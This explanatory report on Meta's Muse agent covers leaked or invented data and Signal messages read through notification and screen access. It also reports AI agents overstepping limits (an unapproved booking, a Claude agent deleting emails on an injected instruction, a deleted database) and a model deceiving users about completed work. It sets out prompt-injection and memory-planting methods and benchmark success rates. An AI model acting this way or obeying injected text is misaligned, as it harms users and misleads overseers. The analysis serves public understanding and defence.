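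Muse could also watch for signs that someone else has taken over, such as a child's voice or a sudden change in spelling, and ask for a fingerprint before continuing. A check that runs every day would interrupt more people by mistake than one that runs once. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users, it would interrupt 25,000 people a day. Muse would also have to analyse the voice of every child who spoke to it, which campaigners want it to avoid.

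## What has gone wrong with Muse so far?

Muse has sometimes done things nobody asked for, even when its user was an adult with their own account. Most of the evidence comes from Meta employees. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), published by Reuters on 18 November, describes more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour since the launch. Many came from a group where employees flag problems to the team building Muse.

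### What Meta's employees reported

One employee was chatting with Muse about weather and tides for fishing when it added "two bank updates": a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse or shared an account with it. He told colleagues he was afraid it was "sending other's bank info to me".

Muse also sent employees messages about career advice they hadn't sought, orders they hadn't placed and a childcare request they hadn't made. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), a Fortune article based on the Reuters report, mentions an unexpected question about parental control over access to a worker's child's data. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more cases. Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table in what one employee called "not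 my conversation", and another said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

The Airbnb case is different because hallucination alone can't explain a real booking. Meta says Muse asks for approval before buying anything. Either Muse went ahead without asking, or the employee approved a step without realising it would commit them to the stay. The account's audit trail should show which happened. Either way, the employee may have had to pay, since Meta's terms hold users responsible for what their agent does.

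Matt Robb, a member of the public, had a similar surprise in September, apparently in the keyboard sale that the Freedom of the Press Foundation described. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb didn't realise Muse had arranged for the buyer to come and collect the item. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority Robb had already given it. Parents would want to know that a stranger was coming, particularly if a child was home alone.

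### The Signal messages

Another employee was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps" and called the reminder an extreme privacy violation. A colleague who had received similar messages replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

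Muse could do this without breaking Signal's encryption. Signal scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it. But the recipient's phone has to display the unscrambled text, and software with access to notifications or the screen can read it there without a key.

Reuters described the employee's post to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what had happened. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. It retrieved the text through its notification access on an Android phone and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop. Both times, Muse bypassed Meta's Connectors and used permissions granted during its initial setup.

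Constantin says the same requests failed on an iPhone. This is probably because Apple sandboxes apps on iPhones and iPads, keeping them away from one another's data. But a Mac lets an app read the whole disk if the user agrees, as Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) explains.

These tests show that Muse can read Signal messages on two common kinds of device. The testers, unlike the employee, had asked Muse to read the messages, so the tests don't show how often it does so unprompted.

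Signal also has its own interest in the matter. It competes with WhatsApp, and its president, Meredith Whittaker, had already argued that agents with near-total access to someone's digital life are incompatible with end-to-end encryption. She said such access would be "a kind of a backdoor" in Signal's case, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. But others can repeat the test without Signal's help, and Meta defended the permissions in its reply but did not dispute that Muse could read the messages.

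Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. According to Ma, Meta added that Android users must opt in to notification access, which other apps can also request. Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

This conflicts with the colleague's claim that notification access was on by default. Meta says employees have different versions of Muse from the public, so access may have been on by default only in theirs. Or the colleague may have granted access while tapping through the setup and then forgotten. Anyone could check the public version by installing it on a newly reset Android phone and recording each screen.

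Even if every user opts in, a father who lets Muse read his notifications so he can hear about a late delivery may not expect it to read his daughter's Signal messages to him. Those messages are safer on an iPhone, but Muse might still read them on his Mac if he also uses Signal there.

### Apple's response

In September, before the trouble with Signal, a columnist for Inc. magazine said that Muse had read his chats in the Messages app on his Mac. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) put the complaint more strongly, accusing Muse of "stealing" past and present messages and uploading them to Meta's cloud even after the user had told it not to.

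Muse runs in the cloud and has to send what it reads there, so the uploading is expected. The allegation that it ignored a refusal is more serious. In the Signal case, the employee didn't remember being asked, but she hadn't told Muse to stay out of her messages. AppleInsider's article and the Inc. column cover the same complaint, so they count as one case.

Apple responded within days, announcing plans on 2 October to make it more obvious when an AI agent asks for access to all the data on a Mac, Nellis wrote in the same Reuters report. The change arrived in the week of the November investigation. Paul says it gives people more control over how agents use their data.

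It is not clear whether this would have stopped Muse from reading Signal on the laptop. A warning about access to all of a Mac's data should help when an agent wants to open files on the disk. In the Reuters test, however, Muse used Apple's accessibility tools, which let it see and operate the screen. Apple built these tools for people with disabilities and can't simply block them, because a blind person may depend on software that reads other apps' windows aloud.

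### Other people's data or made-up data

Reuters could not establish whether Muse had shown employees other people's data or made it up. Muse may have invented the request in the childcare message, in which case there may have been no child involved. But if the request came from another account, a stranger had learned something about a real family's childcare arrangements.

Early in November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to be hallucinating messages in response. He said the hallucinations "unfortunately bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security. Some people had received updates on their Bitcoin balances.

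This could easily happen if, for example, a prompt asks Muse to send something useful to a man whose files contain only tide tables and weather forecasts. The model can still produce the sort of message a helpful assistant might send, and an update on his bank balance is an obvious choice.

The exact figures don't show that the balances were real, because a model can invent a balance down to the cent. Capital One and Charles Schwab are also well known in the United States, so a model could easily come up with both names. The bias toward uncomfortable topics is weaker evidence than it seems, because employees are much more likely to report a strange bank balance than a strange recipe. Their posts would therefore include many alarming messages even if most of what Muse invented was dull.

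A leak is also possible despite the separate virtual machines, because the model can run outside them. If Meta's systems mixed up two requests on the way to or from the model, one user's information could appear in another's chat without anyone breaking into a virtual machine. The coffee table message fits this explanation fairly well, because an offer to contact a seller sounds like part of an errand someone else had started. The message raised concern inside Meta about a "possible cross-account context leak", according to Ma.

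Fortune's article says that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", without saying who confirmed this. Ma was summarising the Reuters investigation, so the sentence shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Roberts had told Reuters only that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations, so some may not have been, and that Meta had already addressed them. The Superintelligence team member's explanation deserves a little more weight because he gave it to colleagues before the story came out, but he too described only what appeared to be happening.

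Hallucination seems the more likely explanation for the bank balances, since Meta has identified a plausible cause and nobody has matched the figures to a real customer. The coffee table message is harder to judge. There may also be more than one cause, and fixing the prompts wouldn't repair a fault that mixed up accounts.

Meta could probably settle individual cases from its logs, if it has kept them. The most useful record would be the exact text the model received just before it wrote about the bank accounts. If the balances were in that text, the model was repeating them, and Meta could trace their source. Otherwise, the model made them up.

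Meta could also check whether any Muse user had those two balances at the time. If each balance were equally likely to be any amount up to $10,000, counting cents, there would be about a million possible values for each account and a trillion possible pairs. Even if 10 million Muse users each had accounts at both banks, the chance of an invented pair matching one of theirs would be only about 1 in 100,000. Real balances aren't spread so evenly, but a match on both figures would still be very strong evidence of a leak.

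Finding no match would prove less, because the figures might have been out of date. Meta would also need users' permission to search, given its policy against accessing their data.

Outsiders have fewer options. They could put distinctive invented facts into several test accounts and see whether any of those facts appeared in a different account. But a handful of accounts among 10 million would be unlikely to catch a rare fault, so Meta would need to run the same test on a much larger scale. Meta could also help by explaining how it fixed the hallucinations. If the strange messages stopped after it changed only the prompts that encourage Muse to start conversations, its explanation that they were hallucinations would be much more convincing.

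### A confirmed exposure and the pre-launch reports

On 20 October, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that outside researchers had accessed 6,800 shared conversations with Muse, including internal company documents. Meta suspended the sharing feature.

The technology news site 404 Media has reported a security flaw in Muse, which Meta has since repaired, that exposed chats users had shared. Since users had chosen to share these chats, the flaw doesn't help explain the messages that employees received, but it is still a serious privacy failure. A mother who shares a chat about the week's school runs with a grandparent presumably expects only the grandparent to read it.

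Employees reported problems with Muse before its public release. The most worrying claim for parents, from Chen's article, is that Muse accessed a child's private photos on iCloud during internal testing. The claim appears to come from staff posts that Paul reported for Reuters on launch day. Reuters is a much better source than Chen's article, but if Chen relied on the Reuters report, the two articles count as only one piece of evidence.

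The claim, as Chen reported it, doesn't specify whose photos they were or whether the employee had linked the iCloud account. The employee may have linked it for another purpose and been shocked when Muse opened pictures of their own child. That would show how much access a permission can give, though the photos might never have left the employee's own Muse. It would be far worse if Muse had opened another family's photos.

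In the launch-day report, Paul also described Muse as modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and pointed out that an agent with access to real accounts can do more harm when it makes mistakes, both to its users and to other people. The employee's sister on Signal, who had only sent a message, is a good example.

### "Isolated incidents" and harm to children

Roberts called the cases Reuters had found "isolated incidents" and said that Meta prioritises safety, tests extensively and keeps improving its protections. The posts do overrepresent problems, because people rarely use a feedback group to report that something worked. Meta also told Fortune that employee testing is meant to produce this kind of feedback. Finding faults is a sign that testing works, but these employees were reporting them after the public had started using Muse.

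The two dozen posts came from Meta's staff, so the fair comparison is with the number of employees using Muse, not the app's more than 10 million downloads. Meta hasn't said how many employees use Muse or how often members of the public report similar problems. Even a fault that affected one account in 100,000 would reach about 100 people if there were 10 million accounts.

Zuckerberg has cited Muse's separate virtual machines and users' control over their connected apps when dismissing calls for industry-wide AI safety standards. He argues that companies already have good reasons to build safe products, because they need customers' trust and want to avoid legal trouble. Meta's decision to suspend chat sharing partly supports him, but those incentives didn't prevent the exposure, since researchers had already accessed thousands of conversations. Some other companies are more cautious about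 agents. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents access customers' accounts and act on customers' behalf, and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site.

None of the published cases shows that Muse has harmed a child. Only the childcare message, the question about a child's data and the iCloud photos directly involve children, and all three came to light through Meta's employees. The Signal tests may be more relevant to children, because outsiders reproduced the access and it could affect anyone who writes to a Muse user, including the user's own children.

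The lack of a known victim is only mildly reassuring, because a ten-year-old whose father's Muse reads her messages would probably never find out. Meta's employees, by contrast, know what Muse is supposed to do and have somewhere to report it when it does something else.

A made-up message could also put a child at risk without exposing anyone's data. Suppose Muse tells a mother that the after-school club has confirmed her son's place for Thursday when it hasn't. She stays at work, and he waits outside the school with nobody to collect him. There is no report of this, but it would be the same kind of error as an invented bank balance. A busy parent would be more likely to believe it.

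## Are other personal AI agents any safer?

A parent put off Muse by these mistakes could switch to another company's agent, such as OpenAI's dots or Google's Gemini Spark, but some of the danger would remain. Personal agents are useful because they can read private information and act on it, and much of what they read comes from strangers.

### Why an agent is riskier than a chatbot

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. A stranger can put an instruction where such an agent will read it, and the agent may then look up something private and send it to the stranger. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities, such as access to the user's inbox or a way to send messages.

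A chatbot with no connected accounts has only the private data its user gives it. Once a user connects an inbox to an agent, the agent has access to both private data and text from strangers, because anyone who knows the address can send an email.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as parts of one text. Developers train models to obey the request and treat the page only as information. The models usually do, but training doesn't guarantee it.

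Suppose a father asks his agent to buy the ingredients for a birthday cake, and the agent opens a recipe page. Someone has added a line in white text on a white background, asking AI assistants to put a pineapple on the shopping list. The father can't see the line, but the agent reads it with the rest of the recipe and may buy the pineapple.

The hidden line could instead be an instruction to remember that the family loves pineapple. If the agent stores that as a fact, it may still be suggesting pineapple months later, and the father will have no reason to connect the suggestions with a recipe he has forgotten.

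In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that he could plant false memories in ChatGPT. He planted notes that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat, and ChatGPT used them in later conversations. He then showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app keep sending the user's conversations to an outsider. OpenAI later closed that leak.

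Few strangers would have reason to tamper with an agent's notes about a particular child. Advertisers have a clearer motive, since they could make money if they got enough households' agents to falsely remember that the family prefers a certain brand of cereal.

*Agents Rule of Two*, published by Meta's own engineers in October 2025, says an agent should do no more than two of these three things in one unsupervised session: handle untrusted text, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the actions, or the developer should provide some other reliable check. Muse needs all three to answer an email, so by Meta's own rule its safety depends heavily on Sentinel and on the user reading Sentinel's requests.

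### How often the attacks succeed

Researchers test agents by giving them ordinary errands, hiding instructions in the material they read and counting how often the agents follow those instructions. *AgentDojo*, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, simulates email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts, with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. Adding a separate program to detect attacks reduced the success rate to 8%.

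Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2025 on a version of its Claude model that operated a web browser. The test had 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. New defences cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one attack that succeeded without them, an email said that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its methods, and warned that even this was a meaningful risk.

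Low figures like these can be misleading if the test attacker doesn't try very hard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. This doesn't disprove Anthropic's result, which came from testing different defences against an adaptive attacker, but it is a good reason to ask how a company tested its agent before trusting the percentage.

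A small success rate also matters more when an attack is easy to repeat. If someone sent the same malicious email to 100,000 inboxes that agents read, about 1,000 attacks would succeed at a rate of 1%, and about 11,200 at 11.2%.

All these tests are older than Muse and dots, so they give only a rough idea of the risk from either. Stronger models may resist attacks better, and a check outside the model can stop an action even after an attack on the model has succeeded. Sentinel might block an email that an attacker had caused Muse to write, though not necessarily a false note. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

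Agents also have ordinary software flaws. Grush points to one in Muse's Mac app, which Meta has fixed. Malicious software already on the computer could redirect the user's dictation and take over the assistant's permissions without having to trick the model.

### Muse, dots and Gemini Spark

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Muse. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), gives more detail on how they work. At first only some paying ChatGPT customers could use them. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and to more countries, including Britain and the EU (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

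| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Connected accounts, websites and, with the user's permission, phone notifications or a Mac's screen | More than 4,000 apps through plug-ins |
| Where it runs | A separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Its own cloud computer |
| How the user contacts it | Muse app, WhatsApp, website or Charm | ChatGPT, text message, Slack, Teams or voice call |
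| When it asks first | Before emails and purchases, with fewer requests for lower-risk actions | Before starting a refund request, in OpenAI's example |
| What it remembers | Facts and inferences about the user and the people around them | The user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work |
| Who pays | Free tier, subscriptions and a planned cut of transactions | ChatGPT subscribers |
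| Minimum age | 18 | 13 for ChatGPT in general |

Like Muse, OpenAI's dots keep working when the user is away and make suggestions unprompted. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects that the television a user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, begins to claim the difference. To do that, it needs information about what the household buys. A dot with access to the same receipts and school emails as Muse could gather much the same information about a child.

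OpenAI's artwork for dots also shows a row of colourful, fuzzy characters. The journalist Casey Newton tested one, a pillowy blue cloud named Kicker, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Newton's reporting for Platformer. Kicker turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and found the lease it needed to help with an insurance form. Newton judged it very capable and focused on real work. The objection that Jolly is too cuddly for an adult's assistant probably applies to Kicker too.

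A 13-year-old can set up a free Muse account by getting past the age check, but needs a paid plan to get a dot. The subscription is an obstacle, but it wasn't designed to protect children, and it disappears if a parent already pays for ChatGPT and leaves it open on the family computer. It may also be temporary, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

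Since ChatGPT accepts teenagers, a parent choosing between the two should check whether dots have an age limit of their own.

OpenAI's record is no reason to assume that dots are trustworthy. The day before the launch, the company announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots run on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better behaved. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the fault and withholding the model. But falsely reporting that a job is done is a serious failing in an agent that parents might rely on to confirm a place at an after-school club.

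Like Meta, OpenAI has made training on consumers' data the default. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined an earlier ChatGPT feature for connecting outside accounts and found that ChatGPT could combine information from those accounts with what it already remembered, and might store some of it. The setting that lets OpenAI use data to improve its models was on by default for ordinary consumers and off for businesses and some other organisations. For the earlier ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also allowed a limited number of staff and contractors to view content, including screenshots, for purposes such as investigating abuse. They could also use it to improve the model unless the user had opted out. These rules came before dots and may not all apply to them.

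OpenAI's earlier agent was more restricted. When ChatGPT agent came out in 2025, the company told Sherwood News that it had trained the agent to ask before buying anything and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. OpenAI's testers had worried that new kinds of prompt injection could expose users' personal data. Refusing a whole category of task is a blunt safeguard, but it doesn't depend on users reading approval requests carefully.

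Google's Gemini Spark has a narrower reach than Muse. Grush describes its agent features as tied mostly to Google's own services and similar tools, while Meta gives Muse much deeper control over the user's apps and system. Gemini Spark should therefore be less likely to pick up a child's Signal message from a parent's screen. This would help much less for a family that relies on Gmail and Google Calendar, since the school's emails and the dentist's appointments are already there.

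### Amazon shuts Muse out

Other companies have to decide whether to allow these agents on their services. Amazon blocked Muse from its store on 20 September, twelve days after the launch. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove it from the assistant entirely. Meta declined, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*.

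Amazon said it blocked Muse for reasons of security, privacy and transparency. Its terms require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in each request to the site, and Amazon said Muse made purchases without doing so. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, reports that Amazon also objected to Muse's ability to open a customer's account pages and purchase history when asked. A few years of orders for nappies, school shoes and birthday presents would give a fair idea of how many children live in a house and how old they are.

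Amazon also accused Muse of capturing customers' login details. TechSpot points out that this accusation partly contradicts Meta's assurance that the agent never sees a password. Even if the agent never sees it, Meta's system stores the login, so an outside company still holds the customer's Amazon credentials.

Amazon also has money at stake. It earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the sponsored listings. Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* on 25 November that the two companies were negotiating, with search results and advertising among the main issues. People familiar with the talks said Amazon also feared that agents would weaken its relationship with shoppers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said Amazon could let outside agents in if they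 offered a "fair exchange of value".

The talks about advertising suggest that Amazon is concerned about more than undisclosed access, which labeling Muse's requests would largely resolve. But its complaint about disclosure can be valid even if it also profits from the block. Amazon is also trying to keep out Google's and OpenAI's agents, so a particular distrust of Meta can't explain its policy. Meta has a financial interest too, since it plans to earn a share of the sales, and Zuckerberg has called shopping the most common use of Muse.

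Amazon had already been in a similar dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its user. In November 2025 Amazon sued, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was doing the shopping. Amazon won a temporary order the following March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), but lost on appeal in August. Deutscher notes that the appeals court didn't stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms.

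### Banks want to keep control

A JPMorgan Chase spokesperson told Fortune that the bank also blocks agents that log in with a customer's own credentials, but supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through open banking providers (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke more broadly on 13 October, saying it would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" to let just any agent in.

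A bank can't easily tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password, and the password usually gives access to everything. Open banking lets the customer share particular information without handing over the login. Muse already uses Plaid, an open banking service, to read balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details. So even if a bank refuses to let Muse move money, Muse may still be able to read a statement, which can reveal payments to a child's therapist as plainly as an email can.

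Dimon didn't cite a case in which Muse had misused an account. Hong's article connects Dimon's remarks with incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including a criminal campaign that took more than 600,000 card records. Those agents were intruders, which is a different problem from a customer's assistant making a mistake. The bank's concern is closer to an Axios report that some outside agents appeared to have exceeded their customers' instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

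Other American firms have set similar limits. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, reports that Citigroup won't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and that Bank of America's chief executive wants a human involved in authorising payments before money leaves. The broker Charles Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents while it builds an official channel where agents could see balances and research but not transfer money. In Germany, Scalable Capital lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok if they approve each trade, but the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals.

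Banks may have a commercial reason for caution too. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could set off a new kind of bank run by constantly moving customers' money to whichever account paid the most. The average American current account pays about 0.1% interest, or $10 a year on $10,000, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%, or $330 to $500. Banks rely on those cheap deposits to make loans. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear completely exaggerated because customers can already switch online in a few minutes. They can, but many don't bother, and an agent would do it for them.

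Dimon also warned that customers who give an outside agent access to their account must take responsibility for that decision. His position protects the bank. If Meta's terms also make users responsible for what Muse does, a parent has to decide whether to give it access knowing that neither company will take responsibility.

In response to such blocks, Meta is developing a proposed standard called Poppy with Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service. Under Poppy, a personal agent would identify itself to a business and obtain the customer's permission. This would deal with Amazon's complaint about disclosure, but not necessarily with the problem of a borrowed phone. A shop may know that it is serving a mother's Muse without knowing that her nine-year-old is giving the instructions.

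### What a family could leave behind

Switching from Muse to another capable agent wouldn't remove the risks of connecting a parent's accounts. The new agent could still read about the child, store a mistaken inference, follow an instruction hidden in an email or act on something it had made up. This last kind of error isn't unique to Meta. Grush mentions a coding agent running on Claude that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. A child could also borrow a parent's phone and talk to whatever agent is on it.

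Other parts of the warning concern decisions that Meta made and could reverse. Meta could stop Muse from engaging in sexual role-play, which isn't needed for tasks like booking a dentist, and let its voice use the word "AI". Meta also chose to put Muse inside WhatsApp, offer it free, sell it in a device that looks like a toy, and have it keep a page on everyone in the user's life, with notes on their conflicts.

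Showing that a competitor has made better choices is harder. Muse's person pages became known because a researcher obtained its internal instructions, and OpenAI's general description of what a dot learns doesn't rule out something similar. Outsiders could learn more by connecting the same invented family's inbox to Muse, a dot and Gemini Spark, then comparing the notes each one makes about the children.

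## What is Meta's record with chatbots and minors?

Meta let teenagers use its earlier chatbots, and in 2025 journalists found that some of these would talk about sex with accounts registered to minors. The main chatbot is Meta AI, the general assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta also offered AI characters, which are chatbots with their own names and personalities, and let users make more with a tool called AI Studio. Critics who distrust Meta's promises about Muse usually have in mind this history and several court cases that are mostly about social media.

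### Sexual role-play with teenage accounts

The Wall Street Journal published its tests of these chatbots on 26 April 2025. In one, a chatbot with the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena played out a graphic sexual scenario with a user who had identified as a 14-year-old girl, according to 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio*. The tests also involved Disney characters, and a Disney spokesman said the company would never authorise such scenarios and demanded that Meta stop, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the Journal's text.

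Meta called the testing manipulative. A spokesperson described the scenarios as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", according to Startup Daily's *Meta’s celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minor*. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of interactions with users under 18 over 30 days, according to *Meta’s AI Chatbots Face Scrutiny Over Inappropriate Interactions with Minors* from The Day After AI, a small news site.

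Even 0.02% could be a large number of sexual exchanges. If teenagers had 100 million exchanges with the chatbots in a month, a hypothetical number, 0.02% would be 20,000. The percentage also doesn't measure how many children had them. And Meta didn't explain in its reply why the chatbots would have sexual exchanges with an account it had on file as a child's. The tester hadn't pretended to be an adult, so no age check had failed.

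Meta nevertheless changed its products after the Journal shared its findings. It blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and restricted explicit audio in celebrity voices. 404 Media found that Instagram was also blocking minors from AI Studio. The safeguards didn't fully work at first, as the Journal still got around them in later tests, according to The Day After AI.

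*Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) reports that staff in several departments had raised concerns. Anonymous sources familiar with the decision told the Journal that Zuckerberg had pushed to loosen the chatbots' limits to make them as engaging as possible, including an exception to the ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Documents that became public the following January support part of their account.

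### Rules that permitted "sensual" chats

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document it had obtained, which set out in about 200 pages how the company's chatbots could behave. One line allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The next line prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, says the document also let the chatbots generate false medical information.

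The two reports describe different failures. The scenario with the John Cena voice would have broken even the rules in Meta's document, but a chatbot that flirted with a 13-year-old without describing sexual acts would have been following them.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that it didn't comply with the company's broader policies and that the company had changed the standards. According to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, a repost of a news story, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had its chief ethicist. If so, it is hard to dismiss the document as one employee's mistake.

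### Teenagers in distress

In 2025, Common Sense Media also tested how Meta AI responds to teenagers in crisis. It found that the safety systems regularly missed clear signs of self-harm and suicide risk, and that Meta AI sometimes joined in planning dangerous activities. Partly because of these results, Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use the assistant.

The tests also found that Meta AI conversed with teenagers who expressed harmful thoughts but often told those who asked for healthy support, "Sorry, I can't help". A safety filter may have caused this unintentionally. A filter that looks for words such as "depressed" or "therapist" could block a request for help and miss a dangerous conversation that avoids those words.

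Another finding is more relevant to Muse. According to Common Sense Media, Meta AI's memory picked out the most worrying parts of conversations, such as extreme weight-loss goals, and kept bringing them up. For example, a girl who once mentioned a target weight might be reminded of it when she asked for a recipe. Remembering a user's goals and following up on them normally makes an assistant useful.

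These tests show what Meta AI would do, but not how often real teenagers experienced it. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules, so it isn't neutral. But it found failures in ordinary safety behaviour, not only in elaborate scenarios, which makes Meta's reply to the Journal less persuasive here.

### Letters, a hearing and a federal inquiry

Politicians responded quickly to each report. On 29 April 2025, three days after the Journal's article, senators wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "appalled" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, followed with a letter about Meta AI on 27 May. They pointed out that nearly a billion people used the assistant each month and that its personas could send selfies and hold live voice conversations (South Carolina Attorney General's office, 2025).

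The day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and produce documents, and complained that it had retracted the rules only after they came to light. He chaired a Senate hearing on 16 September, where Torney (2025), who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, testified that Meta AI and other chatbots posed unacceptable risks and that this was "not a theoretical problem", because children were already using them at massive scale.

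That same month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to provide information about companion chatbots and their effects on children. Such orders let the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It isn't clear what the FTC has concluded from the answers, or whether Hawley's inquiry has produced any findings. So far, the best-documented consequences for Meta have come from state courts and from changes Meta made itself.

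### What Meta changed

After the Reuters report, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or engage in inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. It then announced parental controls, and in early 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters. The pause is the strongest of these measures because it prevents teenagers from talking to the characters at all, while training only makes certain replies less likely and parental controls work only if a parent turns them on. Teenagers could still use Meta AI itself during the pause.

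The closest thing to an independent check came in November 2025, before the pause. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford Medicine laboratory tested Meta AI alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, which suggests that this kind of retraining has some effect. But all four consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect about 20% of young people. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025), the full assessment, rates the overall risk of using them for emotional support as "Unacceptable".

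A chatbot can learn fairly easily to respond when a teenager writes "I want to hurt myself". It is harder to recognize the danger when she mentions over several weeks that she isn't sleeping, has stopped seeing her friends and feels that everyone is watching her. No single message is alarming, so a chatbot that treats each one as a separate request may just offer advice about sleep. Meta's chatbots failed in this way, and so did its competitors'.

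The November tests concerned mental health, so they don't show whether Meta's new limits on romance worked. In 2026, a Common Sense Media list still gave Meta AI the worst risk rating, "Unacceptable", while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for under-13s were rated "High". The list appears beside an item from March, but Meta AI's rating may be based on the 2025 tests rather than new ones. A convincing check would be to repeat the Journal's conversations on teenage accounts today and publish how many attempts it took to get round the safeguards.

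### The objections inside Meta

In January 2026, New Mexico made public some of Meta's internal messages as part of a lawsuit against the company. The state alleged that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions despite safety staff's warnings that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

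The messages are more mixed than the headline suggests. According to a February 2024 summary, Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams proposed and a framework of "choice and non-censorship", but he also wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* adds that he wrote none of the disclosed messages. They are accounts by other employees, who may have simplified or misunderstood his views. Meta said that New Mexico had painted a "flawed and inaccurate picture", according to Gairola (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens*.

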